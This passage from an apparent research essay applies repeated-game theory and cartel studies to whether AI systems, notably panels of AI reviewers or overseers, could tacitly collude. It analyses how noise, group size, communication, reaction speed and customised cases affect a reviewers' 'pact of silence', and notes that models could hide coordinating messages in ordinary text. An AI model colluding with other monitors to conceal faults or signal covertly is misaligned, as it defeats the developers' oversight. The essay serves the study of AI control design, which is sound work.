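Suppose each agent's move produces its own signal, independently of the other's. Let x be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, and y the share in which a given agent cooperates while the other defects. If that agent always defected instead, it would gain 2x + y per round on average, since defecting is worth an extra 2 against a cooperator and an extra 1 against a defector. Its partner could detect the change only in rounds when the agent should have cooperated, so with the clearer signal the detectability is 0.111 × (x + y). The limit becomes

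(2x + y)² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.111 × (x + y) × payoff variance.

No discount factor allows cooperation in every round, because the payoff would never vary while an agent would gain 2 by defecting. The table gives the largest share of rounds in which both agents could cooperate without violating either agent's limit.

| Chance of a bad signal (cooperating, defecting) | Detectability | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
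|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 | 0.111 | 61% | 95% |
| 0.45, 0.50 | 0.0101 | 3% | 61% |

The 61% appears twice because it depends only on the product of detectability and δ/(1 − δ), the weight agents put on the future. If the signal is eleven times less informative but that weight is eleven times larger, the figure stays the same.

These percentages are upper limits, and real plans may fall well short of them. With the noisier signal at δ = 0.9, the limit also allows the agents to take turns defecting, since their payoffs then swing between 0 and 5. But that plan fails too if the only punishment is permanent mutual defection, because the agent whose turn it is to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting and lose at most about 0.7.

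The limit covers every equilibrium in the sense used so far, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. It holds whether all the agents see the signals, each sees its own, or a mediator sees them and tells the agents what to do. The main requirement is that every signal must be possible whatever the agents do. The theorem doesn't apply if, for example, a log entry could prove that a reviewer had reported its partner.

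Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse. If everyone sees the signals, each agent's conduct has its own signal, and no signal is extremely rare, then agents can sustain almost any outcome that beats the one-shot equilibrium once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ. The required ratio can be very large, though. In a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs and very short rounds, agents can't get within 10% of full cooperation if the ratio is below 2, but the converse doesn't guarantee that they can until the ratio is above about 340. Most practical cases may well lie between these values, where neither theorem establishes whether agents can get that close.

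### More agents behind the same signal

Drexler lists having many actors as a condition that disrupts collusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show when it does. They first consider a group whose members see only whether everybody cooperated. Without noise, that yes-or-no signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because it reveals every defection. Now suppose each member defects by accident 10% of the time. One member's deliberate defection then changes the signal only if nobody else defects by accident. The chance of that is 66% in a group of five and 0.6% in a group of fifty.

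The general result depends on how the information available per agent compares with the discount rate, 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure information by channel capacity, which is the most that a signal can reduce uncertainty, in expectation, about what the agents did. A signal with k possible values has a channel capacity of at most log k. If channel capacity divided by the number of agents is much smaller than the discount rate, then in every equilibrium the agents behave, on average, almost as if there were no future. Fifty agents that share one fixed signal therefore need a discount rate about ten times lower than five agents would.

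Having separate information about each agent removes most of this effect, because the total amount of information then grows with the number of agents. Random audits that reveal each agent's conduct with some probability are close to the most efficient way to use limited information.

Agents that can only punish everyone at once do far worse. The patience they need grows exponentially with the size of the group, because one agent's defection hardly ever decides whether the group fails its test. Large cartels seem to avoid this kind of punishment. For example, the maple syrup producers' federation in Quebec, which has more than 7,000 members, monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules.

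If a large panel of AI overseers agreed to stay silent but couldn't tell which member raised an alarm, it would have to punish everyone to enforce the agreement. This reliance on group punishment protects the developer only if false alarms are fairly common. If they are rare, the panel is closer to the noiseless example, in which one shared signal is enough to enforce the plan. The number of overseers tempted to break the silence also matters, because the theorem limits the average temptation across the group. If only one member would gain by raising an alarm, the others need information only about that member, however large the panel is.

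### Private signals and an uncertain future

In theory, agents can often sustain cooperation even when each sees only its own signal, but the strategies that achieve this may depend on knowing the discount factor exactly. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study equilibria that don't require this knowledge. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies remain best replies at every discount factor above some level. AI systems that don't know how long they will keep working together are in roughly the same position as players who don't know their exact discount factor.

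If agents see each other's moves perfectly, a version of the folk theorem survives. But suppose that each agent sees only a private signal, that the errors in different agents' signals are independent, and that every signal is always possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is then defection in every round. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the plan is for both agents to cooperate, and for agent 1 to punish agent 2 after a bad signal.
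2. Agent 1 gets a bad signal. It knows that agent 2 was following the plan, so it puts the signal down to error. Because errors are independent, it also learns nothing about what agent 2 saw.
3. Agent 1 therefore expects the same behaviour from agent 2 as it would after a good signal. It has no reason to respond differently, unless punishing and not punishing are worth exactly the same to it.
4. Agent 2 can create that exact balance by choosing its own later moves so that future rewards offset what agent 1 would gain now. But the balance depends on how much agent 1 values the future, so a slightly different discount factor destroys it.

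This is the strongest theoretical result against tacit collusion under noise, but its conditions are narrow. It requires agents' errors to be independent, which Cavounidis and colleagues call a special case. Two AI reviewers that read the same faulty log, for example, make the same errors. The result also requires agents to respond to arbitrarily small differences in payoff. An agent that ignores tiny losses could keep punishing.

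It doesn't extend to every game either. Cavounidis and colleagues give a counterexample in which two players each choose to be aggressive or peaceful. They get 4 each if both are peaceful and nothing if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. With private signals that are right 90% of the time, both players can be peaceful in every odd round at any discount factor above about 0.78, even though each would gain in that round by being aggressive.

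### People cooperate more than the theory allows

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which everyone saw the same noisy signal. The players earned less as noise increased, as the theory predicts. They earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise, but more than it when there was a lot. Their behaviour best fitted a strategy of comparing the latest signal with a single cutoff, much like Green and Porter's trigger price.

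In a later experiment, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) kept the game fixed and varied whether players had perfect information, noisy public signals or noisy private signals. People sustained cooperation under all three. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient when the signals were noisy, which reduced the damage from false signals. According to the paper's 2015 version, players with private signals were less forgiving than players with public ones.

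Leniency lets people avoid much of the harm from mistaken punishment, but it doesn't explain why they don't exploit one another's leniency, as purely self-interested players would. The theoretical maximum assumes that players defect whenever doing so benefits them, and many people apparently don't. Models trained on human text may have picked up some of the same habits, which weakens the case for relying on noise to keep AI systems from coordinating.

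Noise and group size still mattered in other experiments. Reacting quickly normally helps people collude, but in the experiment in Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo's *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, it stopped helping when prices were noisy. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2013 experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which larger groups cooperated less.

### Comparing notes restores collusion

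Private signals obstruct collusion much less if agents can tell each other what they saw. *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) studies two firms that can't see each other's prices or sales. Each firm's sales are so noisy that it can hardly tell from them whether its rival has cut prices. But the two firms' sales are more closely correlated when their prices are similar than when one undercuts the other. If the firms exchange sales figures, they can use this correlation to help detect price cuts, even though neither can verify the other's figures.

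A simpler version uses the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent's private signal is good or bad with equal probability, whatever the agents do. The two signals match 95% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one defects. If the agents can't communicate, neither can learn anything about its partner from its own signal. Either could defect in every round without the other noticing, so both defect every time.

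If the agents announce their signals simultaneously after each round, they can treat a mismatch as a sign of defection. A mismatch has a 5% chance if both cooperated and a 50% chance if one defected. These are the same odds as in the example at the start of this section, so four rounds of punishment again sustain cooperation worth about 2.73 per round. An agent doesn't gain by lying. If it defected, it can't guess its partner's signal better than chance, and if it cooperated, lying would raise the chance of a mismatch from 5% to 95%.

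Awaya and Krishna show that, for any fixed high discount factor, there are markets where firms that exchange reports earn more than they could in any equilibrium without communication. Noisier sales figures strengthen the arrangement because they make it harder for a firm that cheats to guess what its rival will report. Real cartels have communicated in similar ways. American sugar refiners met every week, and the lysine and citric acid cartels exchanged sales figures.

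The general limit above is the same in these situations, because it counts all the agents' signals together, whoever holds them. A developer who makes each reviewer's view of the others noisy therefore also has to stop the reviewers from sharing what they see. In the simplified example, one bit of communication per agent per round is enough, which is very little for language models that can hide messages in ordinary text. Extremely patient agents may not need a separate channel. Awaya and Krishna point to a 2013 theorem by Sugaya in which players communicate through their moves in the game.

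### When less information helps colluders

Knowing more doesn't always make it easier for agents to collude, because an agent can also use information about a partner's past conduct to work out when it can safely cheat.

With the shared signal that turns bad 10% of the time when both agents cooperate and 20% when one defects, punishing both agents after a bad signal was worthless at any level of patience. A mediator can do better by withholding the signals and announcing a punishment only if both signals in a two-round block were bad. This happens 1% of the time if the agents cooperate and 2% if one of them defects once. A punishment that lowers each agent's total payoff by about 200 is then enough to deter defection. On average, it lowers each agent's payoff by 2 per block, or 1 per round, so the agents average about 2 per round instead of 1. So large a punishment is possible only if the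 discount factor is at least slightly above 0.995.

This works only because the agents don't see the signals as they arrive. An agent that saw a good signal in the first round would know that the block could no longer end in punishment, so it would defect in the second round.

Sugaya and Wolitzky use the same idea in their proof. They replace any repeated game with a "blind" version in which a mediator sees all the signals and privately recommends moves to the players, who see none. Every equilibrium outcome of the original game is also possible in the blind one. In a 2018 paper on privacy in cartels, they argued that real cartels can gain by hiding their members' sales and prices from one another, since firms that know less are less able to choose a good moment to cheat. So AI agents that can't see one another's records may still be able to collude, particularly if another system sees the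 records and tells them what to do.

Better knowledge of market conditions can undermine collusion as well. In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024) describe their 2019 model, in which competing sellers forecast demand before they set prices. Better forecasts let the sellers adapt their prices to demand, which raises profits, but also let each seller see when undercutting would pay most.

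For example, suppose two sellers split a market in which demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and each unit sold brings a profit of 1. A seller that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole market once, and afterwards competition drives both sellers' profits to zero. Without forecasts, undercutting gains an expected 1 now and loses an expected 1 in every later round, so the sellers can collude if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5. If they can forecast demand perfectly, undercutting gains 1.5 when demand is high and the later losses stay the same, so full collusion requires a δ of at least 0.6. The forecasts therefore make full collusion impossible for sellers with a δ between 0.5 and 0.6, but make no difference to very patient sellers.

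By the same logic, an AI reviewer that can predict which reports will earn an unusually large reward has more reason to break a pact of silence on those reports. Knowing more about the partner has a different effect. Miklós-Thal and Tucker also ran a small two-week market simulation with MBA students, with three sellers in each market. Average prices were closer to the level that maximises joint profits when the students could use automatic rules, such as "match the lowest competitor's price", than when they had to enter every price by hand.

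## Why can more ways to cheat and faster reactions undermine collusion?

The prisoner's dilemma gives each agent only one way to cheat and one chance per round to do it. Most real agents can cheat in many ways, some very slight, and software can react within seconds. Agents with more options need a signal that can distinguish more kinds of cheating, and agents that react faster have less evidence for each decision.

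### How many signal values do agents need?

In the earlier example, the signal turned bad 10% of the time when both agents cooperated and 20% of the time when one defected. Punishing both agents cancelled everything they gained by cooperating.

Suppose instead that the signal can also point to a suspect, and has three values, "clear", "agent 1" and "agent 2". It points to an agent 10% of the time if that agent cooperates and 20% if it defects. The suspect pays the other agent a fine of 20. Defecting gains 2 but raises the expected fine by 0.1 × 20 = 2, so an agent gains nothing on average by defecting. When both cooperate, each receives fines as often as it pays them and keeps the full 3 per round on average. If agents can't pay each other but are patient enough, they can get nearly the same result by lowering the suspect's later payoffs and raising the other agent's.

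In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a general folk theorem for agents who all see the same noisy signal. Its central condition is that no two agents' deviations change the signal's probabilities in exactly the same way. This condition can hold if the signal has enough possible values.

Suppose agent 1 has m actions and agent 2 has n. Each action produces a list of probabilities for the signal values while the other agent keeps to the plan. That makes m + n lists, but the plan's own list is counted once for each agent, so at most m + n − 1 are independent. Telling every deviation apart, including random mixtures of actions, requires m + n − 1 independent lists. Since lists of k numbers can include at most k independent ones, the signal needs at least m + n − 1 values.

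Two agents with 2 actions each therefore need 3 signal values, and two agents with 50 actions each need 99. To see why two values are too few even for 2 actions each, suppose agent 1's defection raises the chance of a bad signal from 5% to 50%, and agent 2's raises it from 5% to 40%. Agent 1 can then produce the same signal probabilities as agent 2's defection by defecting about 78% of the time.

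According to *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), an economist's notes on the paper, nearly every game has a suitable plan if the signal can take at least as many values as any two players have actions combined.

These conditions are sufficient for the folk theorem, but not necessary for cooperation, which may still be possible when they fail. The four-round punishments in the previous section relied on a signal with only two values and still sustained cooperation worth about 2.73 per round. Agents only need to deter deviations that would benefit the deviator, so adding actions that no agent would gain from using makes little difference. A signal with 99 values can still be too noisy to be much use, because the general limit on noise applies regardless of the number of values.

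### Small deviations are harder to deter

A larger action space also lets agents cheat by small amounts. Suppose two firms restrict their output and start a price war whenever the price falls more than two standard deviations below its expected level. Chance alone triggers a price war 2.3% of the time. If one firm overproduces enough to lower the expected price by one standard deviation, the probability of a price war rises to 15.9%. If it overproduces by a tenth as much, the probability rises only to 2.9%.

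The small deviation earns at least a tenth as much as the large one, but it adds only about 4% as much risk of a price war. A war just costly enough to deter the large deviation therefore leaves the small one profitable. To deter both, the war would have to cost more than twice as much, and the firms would pay that cost every time the price fell by chance. A less extreme trigger price would respond better to small deviations, but it would start more wars by mistake.

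A two-action model leaves out this problem because its agents can only cheat fully or not at all. An AI reviewer that is supposed to overlook all of its partner's faults could cheat slightly by reporting a minor one now and then.

### A team judged only by success or failure

If a signal has very few values, even extremely patient agents may be unable to cooperate fully. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) considers two partners who work on a project and can see whether it succeeds, but not each other's effort. If their efforts are a₁ and a₂, the project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and effort a subtracts q × a² from the payoff of the partner who makes it. The table shows the results for q = 2.8.

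| | Effort per partner | Chance of success | Payoff per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Best possible outcome | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

Repeating the game recovers only about a third of what the partners lose by acting selfishly, and greater patience doesn't help as long as they discount the future at all. Even when both partners put in the amount of effort that is best for them jointly, the project fails 29% of the time. They can't tell who caused a failure, so they would have to punish both, which would hurt them too much. Instead, they work so hard that the project fails only if someone shirks. They then never punish by mistake, but they put in more effort than the extra success is worth. If effort is even more burdensome (q of 3 or more), no equilibrium of the repeated game gives them a higher average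 payoff than the one-shot equilibrium.

The partners would do much better if only one partner's effort were hidden. They could then reward or punish that partner by adjusting the other's payoff, as Radner and colleagues explain, and patient partners could come close to the best possible outcome. *fudenberg levine and maskin* attributes the original failure to the small number of possible outcomes.

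The result also depends on how the partners use their information. For a version with a limited set of effort levels, *Private Strategy and Efficiency* constructs an equilibrium in which the partners use their own past actions as well as the shared signal. They earn more than in the best symmetric equilibrium based on the signal alone.

### Do people cooperate less when they have more options?

Experiments on the size of the action space have had mixed results. Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, used a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared project. Groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer options. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, add that the study compared two options with ten and found a difference only in the early rounds, and none for pairs.

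Martínez-Martínez and Normann found a much larger effect in their own experiment. They had 142 people play prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two to nine, with games that lasted a minute on average. Some could only cooperate or defect, while others could choose any level of cooperation with a slider. Everyone could change their choice at any moment. Without the slider, the average cooperation rate was 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. With the slider, the rate was much lower in small groups. Their regression implies a drop of roughly 15 to 25 percentage points for pairs, depending on the payoffs.

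The slider let players start with a little cooperation and build up, but too few were willing to go first. The experiment had only three sessions with the slider and three without, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) had people play the game once, against ten opponents at the same time. Those who could choose separately for each opponent cooperated less than those who had to make the same choice for all ten.

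In other experiments, extra options raised cooperation in some cases and had no effect in others. In *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022), players took turns helping each other. The helper gave up as many as 6 points, and the recipient gained as many as 15. Some players could only help fully or not at all, while others had 13 levels of help. Among groups of 12 strangers, the extra levels raised cooperation by about half in some versions, because fewer people refused to help at all. They made no difference when a little help produced little benefit, or when the same two people played together throughout. The paper also cites an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which extra options had no effect on fixed pairs.

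A developer therefore can't count on a large action space to discourage cooperation. But these experiments provide little evidence about small deviations that are hard to detect. Martínez-Martínez and Normann, like Camera and colleagues, showed players the exact average level of cooperation in their group, so noise can't explain their results.

### Why faster reactions can make collusion impossible

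When agents see each other's moves perfectly, reacting faster helps them cooperate, because a defector gains less before the others respond. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea let pairs of people adjust their choices continuously for 60 seconds. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. It was less than half that when they divided the same game into eight rounds, and near zero when people played only once.

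Noise can reverse this effect. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), studied two firms that choose how much to produce and see only a noisy market price, as in Green and Porter's model. They proved that collusion becomes impossible if three conditions hold together:

1. Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
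2. The firms can react to it very quickly.
3. The price depends only on the firms' total output, so it doesn't reveal which firm overproduced.

Suppose the firms make decisions 100 times as often. A firm that cheats for one period gains only a hundredth as much, so it can be deterred even if cheating raises the chance of a price war by only a hundredth as much. But the average price over such a short period has ten times the standard deviation, so the chance of starting a war by mistake in each period falls only to about a tenth. With 100 times as many periods, mistaken wars break out about ten times as often per year. As the periods become even shorter, these wars cancel the entire gain from colluding.

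The firms can't solve this by judging each other on a longer record, because they would still see the early prices. High early prices make it safer to cheat later, as with the two-round blocks in the previous section. After a low price, each firm would also like the other to bear the cost of cutting output to prevent a price war. Firms that can't change their output until the end of the longer period don't have these temptations.

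Sannikov and Skrzypacz give a numerical example in which full collusion would raise profits 12.5% above the competitive level. The annual interest rate is 10%, and random shocks to the daily price are about as large as the price itself. If the firms change output 100 times a year, they can raise profits by at most 1.5%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 10% if they change output once a year, and almost nothing if they change it daily.

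Small deviations account for much of this effect. If the firms only had to deter the single most profitable deviation, they could still raise profits by about 9% with 100 decisions a year. But with much shorter periods, that deviation alone would prevent collusion.

Very slow reactions also hurt collusion, because a cheating firm profits for a long time before the other can respond. Collusion is easiest at some intermediate speed. How fast is too fast depends on how patient the firms are. For any fixed period length, they can get close to full collusion if the interest rate is low enough. They can then threaten much harsher punishments and reserve them for extremely low prices. So the result doesn't imply that acting quickly is enough to stop AI agents from colluding.

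### Why payments don't help, and how the lysine cartel recovered

The fines at the start of this section avoided waste by moving money from one agent to the other. They don't work here, because overproduction by either firm lowers the price in the same way. If firm 2 has to pay firm 1 whenever the price is low, firm 2 has a reason to hold back its output, but firm 1 has a reason to overproduce. The payment weakens one firm's incentive to hold back as much as it strengthens the other's. To restrain both, the firms need punishments that reduce their joint profit, and these again cost too much when the firms react quickly.

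There are exceptions. Suppose the firms take turns being the only producer, and each produces at full capacity on its turn. The producing firm then can't overproduce to collect a payment, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the firms can earn the full monopoly profit by paying each other. The firms could also get close to that profit by committing to unlimited payments to an outsider after low prices, but not if they can only pay what they have.

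Cartels can solve the problem more simply by collecting separate information about each firm. The cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching the market. European executives complained about low prices and blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing. ADM's representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers" and suggested finding a solution. The cartel then had a trade association collect each firm's output every month. A firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from the firms that had sold less.

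The monthly figures identified the firm that had cheated and averaged out short-term noise. A developer could accidentally solve the same problem for AI reviewers by giving them a regular breakdown of how strict each one had been. But the figures only help if they provide distinct information about each agent. If the signals about two agents are highly correlated, collusion is still hard to sustain when agents react quickly.

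*The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time* (Bernard and Frei, 2016) proves that a folk theorem can hold even when agents act continuously and see a continuously noisy signal. Speed and noise alone therefore do not rule out collusion, and the impossibility result also requires that agents cannot tell who deviated.

### Sudden events

Fast reactions do less damage to cooperation if information arrives as separate events instead of a continuous stream. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed this in 1991, in the same work that first established that faster reactions can hurt cooperation. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that the damage also depends on whether the events are bad news or good news about what the agents did.

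Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before and punish each other after an incident. Incidents occur on average once a year when both agents cooperate and three times a year when one defects. In a short period, the probability of an incident is p if both cooperate and q = 3p if one defects, so the expected loss from mistaken punishment, 2p/(q − p), is 1 whether the agents act monthly or daily. That leaves them up to 2 of the 3 points they earn by cooperating, still more than the 1 they get when both defect.

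Now suppose the events are successes, which occur three times a year when both cooperate and once a year when one defects. The agents have to punish each other when no success occurs, but on more than 99% of days none occurs even if both cooperate. If they act daily, the expected loss from mistaken punishment is about 362, so cooperating is hopeless.

If a panel of AI overseers has a pact of silence, an alarm raised by one member is a sudden "bad news" event, a sign that someone has broken the pact. If the members can see the alarm, reacting quickly won't prevent them from enforcing the pact. Speed is more likely to undermine a pact between reviewers who see only a continuous, noisy measure of the group's leniency.

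### A laboratory test of reaction speed

Bigoni and colleagues tested the prediction about intermediate speed with 96 students at Tilburg University, who played in pairs. Each player chose to produce 3 or 4 units and saw only a noisy price. Each player's expected payoff was 2 if both produced 3, and 0 if both produced 4. If they chose differently, the expected payoff was 4 for the player who produced 4 units and −1 for the other. Players could change their output every period, every second period or every third period, depending on the version. Collusion was an equilibrium only in the version with changes every second period.

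Over the whole experiment, the results did not support the theory. Players chose the cooperative output 24.7% of the time when they could change their output every period, 25.4% when they could change it every second period, and 20.5% when they could change it every third period. None of the differences were statistically significant.

At first, the players with the fastest reactions cooperated most. But as players gained experience over seven games with different partners, the share who cooperated at the start of a game fell by about five percentage points per game at both the fastest and slowest speeds, while it stayed level at the intermediate speed. Over the last four games, cooperation was significantly higher at the intermediate speed than at the slowest, but not significantly higher than at the fastest. The experiment had only four independent groups of players for each speed, so it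 could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Even at the intermediate speed, a plan to punish low prices worked in theory only if the trigger price was within a narrow range, between about 4.76 and 5.06, and the players had no way to discuss it.

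## What happens when every interaction is different?

In the models so far, agents face the same decision repeatedly, but real work varies more. One code change might fix a typo and the next might rewrite a payment system, so a reviewer's verdict on the first is little help in deciding how strict to be on the second. Interactions are customised if their content or terms differ from case to case, which makes cases hard to compare.

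Customised interactions hinder collusion in two ways. A joint plan has to cover many cases, which makes the selection problem harder. Agents may also be unable to see the terms a partner set in a particular case, or to tell whether those terms broke the plan, which makes enforcement harder. But agents that deal with each other in many cases have more ways to retaliate and more evidence about each other.

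### Personalised prices

The best-studied example is personalised pricing, where a seller sets each customer's price by what it thinks they would pay. In *Pricing algorithms* (2018), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that personalised pricing and tacit coordination were very unlikely to occur together. Sellers that don't communicate would struggle to reach a common understanding of so many prices. Even if they had enough data to work out the same obvious price for each customer, they would make mistakes because there are so many prices to set. Sellers often can't see what their rivals' customers pay, so one could also undercut the others with secret offers and escape punishment.

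The CMA did not test this reasoning, and personalised prices were so rare that a test would have been difficult. When it checked several leading retailers' websites in October 2017, it found no personalised prices except advertised discounts for members. It also cited a European Commission study that found price differences in only 6% of tests, with a median difference below 1.6%. This evidence is old, and personalised discounts may well be more common now.

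The argument about secret offers seems stronger than the one about mistakes. Suppose two sellers each set 1,000 personal prices and have an independent 99% chance of matching on each. They would almost never match on all 1,000, but they would match on about 990 and keep most of the profit from colluding. The mismatches would seriously harm the collusion only if the sellers mistook them for cheating. A seller can't see its rival's secret offers, but it can see its own sales fall when it loses customers to them, so it still has a noisy signal of cheating, as in Green and Porter's model.

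The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke proposed that sellers could collude on a high public price and make secret deals only with their most valuable customers. The CMA objected that nothing in this model stops a seller from making secret offers to everyone else too.

In the literature review *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) also expects personalised pricing to make collusion harder, because it hides prices from competitors and makes agreements more complex. The exception is a market where competing firms get their prices from the same supplier, which can see all the prices and coordinate them.

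According to Dorner's summary of the CMA paper, very advanced algorithms might let firms coordinate on personalised prices for many goods. The CMA itself raised this possibility for firms that communicate explicitly and share information. More capable systems handle complexity better, so complexity is probably a much smaller obstacle for current AI systems than it was for the algorithms of 2018. But without communication, even a very capable system has to infer the prices its rivals keep secret.

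### Pricing algorithms with more customer data

In *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination*, Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024) tested the effect of personalised pricing in simulations. One customer arrived in each round, and the most they would pay was a whole number from 5 to 20. Two algorithms each set a price, and the customer bought from the cheaper one if its price was within that limit. The algorithms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth. Depending on the version, they received no information about the customer, the approximate limit, or the exact limit.

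Xu and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits). Over 1,000 runs, it averaged 0.74 when neither algorithm knew anything about the customer, 0.34 when only one knew the exact limit, and 0.26 when both did.

Better knowledge of demand explains only about a quarter of the fall from 0.74 to 0.26. When every customer was willing to pay exactly 10, which removed all uncertainty about demand, the index was still about 0.6. Splitting these identical sales into separate cases was enough to reduce collusion. When the algorithms also received one of four meaningless signals in each round, and so learned a separate price for each signal, the index dropped to 0.39.

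This is the most direct evidence that customisation hinders collusion, but it doesn't show that customisation weakens enforcement, because the algorithms had no memory of earlier prices and so could not punish each other. Xu and colleagues attribute the high prices to a failure to learn to compete. The two algorithms normally undercut each other in turn, but if something interrupts this, they may both settle on a high price by chance.

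Even algorithms that react to a rival's earlier prices may not be enforcing collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that trained Q-learning agents retaliated against price increases as well as price cuts. When they faced an opponent that punished undercutting, they undercut it anyway and accepted the permanent punishment.

### Sharing a model instead of a plan

Firms can also avoid the selection problem by using similar models to set prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) analyses two firms that sell the same product. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay full price, and offers a discount if it predicts they wouldn't. The firms interact only once, so neither can threaten the other with retaliation.

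Customers are worse off when the two algorithms make the same mistakes, because they are less likely to find a discount at one firm when the other charges full price. The firms may prefer shared mistakes, since a firm that charges full price is then less likely to be undercut. They can even earn more by sharing a less accurate algorithm than by using independent, more accurate ones. Suppose the profit on a sale is 3 at full price and 1 at a discount, and three-quarters of customers are willing to pay full price. If only one firm offers those customers a discount, 90% of them take it. In the model, each firm then earns about 0.90 per customer if both use the same algorithm and it is right 60% of the time. If they use independent algorithms that are right 70% of the time, each earns about 0.89. A firm that switched to the better algorithm alone would earn only about 0.82, so neither has a reason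 to switch.

Jo and colleagues also trained real models on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each firm had its own training data and could choose between two standard methods, random forests and logistic regression. Random forests were more accurate, but two logistic regression models made more similar mistakes than two random forests did. When customers were sensitive to price and the full price was much more profitable than the discount, both firms earned more if both used logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

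The CMA's argument assumes that sellers must find a matching price for each customer and then detect secret discounts. Similar models produce matching prices for any number of customers, and each firm follows its own model's recommendation because that is profitable. So customisation offers little protection against this kind of coordination. It is less clear whether the firms would choose similar models without talking, because there is also an equilibrium in which both use independent, more accurate models.

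### What if partners keep changing?

The partner can also differ from case to case. A developer might draw two reviewers at random from a large pool for each case and hide their identities. A reviewer that reports its partner then faces little risk of retaliation, since the two may never be paired again.

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that a group can still enforce cooperation even if its members know nothing beyond their own experience. Members cooperate until a partner defects against them, and then they defect against everyone they meet. One defection therefore spreads through the group, and eventually others defect against the agent that started it.

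Defection takes longer to spread through a large group. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so a defection takes about ten rounds to reach most of a group of 1,000. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent in a group that size who starts defecting and never stops loses by it only if its discount factor is above roughly 0.93. The threshold is about 0.8 in a group of ten and 0.5 for a fixed pair. Even with 1,000 agents, the patience required is not extreme, because defection spreads so fast.

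Victims must also be willing to pass the punishment on by defecting themselves. A patient victim might prefer to keep cooperating so that defection spreads more slowly. Kandori's result therefore requires that an agent lose enough by cooperating with a defector.

Noise is a more serious problem. Under Kandori's rule, a single mistake eventually destroys cooperation for good. If each agent defects by mistake in 0.1% of its interactions, the chance of at least one mistake in a given round is about 1% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of 1,000.

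In 1994 Glenn Ellison showed that a gentler version of this punishment is less fragile. All the agents see the same random signal, such as a public coin toss, and occasionally use it to return to cooperating together. This limits how long a punishment lasts and can also remove the victims' reason to hold back from punishing. For a group of a given size, cooperation remains nearly efficient if mistakes are rare enough, and they must be rarer in larger groups.

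Reputations make enforcement much easier. Kandori also proved a folk theorem for groups in which each member carries a label that reflects its past conduct, so strangers can punish that member directly. If a developer shows reviewers a partner's record, or lets them recognise the partner by its writing style, random pairing does much less to hinder coordination.

Communication can have a similar effect. In a 2021 paper on community enforcement, Sugaya and Wolitzky assumed that each player has a small chance of being a type that never cooperates, and that any two players meet only rarely. Cooperation then fails if players can't communicate, but letting partners talk when they meet restores it.

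### Pooling the threat of punishment

Agents may also meet the same partner in many places at once instead of changing partners. Economists call this multimarket contact, and it can make collusion easier. If a firm cheats in one market, its rival can retaliate in all of them. But a firm that expects this will cheat in all of them at once. In 1990 Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that these two effects cancel out if the firms and markets are identical and costs rise in proportion to output.

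If the markets differ, pooling them can help. Suppose two AI reviewers meet in two kinds of case. In routine cases, a reviewer who reports its partner gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so mutual leniency requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. In serious cases, the developer pays more for a report, so the reviewer gains 4 now and still loses 2 in every later round. This raises the threshold to 4/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

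If the reviewers treat a report in either kind of case as a breach of the whole arrangement, the combined gain is 6 and the combined later loss is 4, so the threshold for both is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Reviewers with a discount factor of 0.62 could not maintain leniency in serious cases alone, but they can if they also meet in routine ones. The routine cases provide a larger threat than is needed to deter reports in them, and the surplus helps deter reports in the serious ones.

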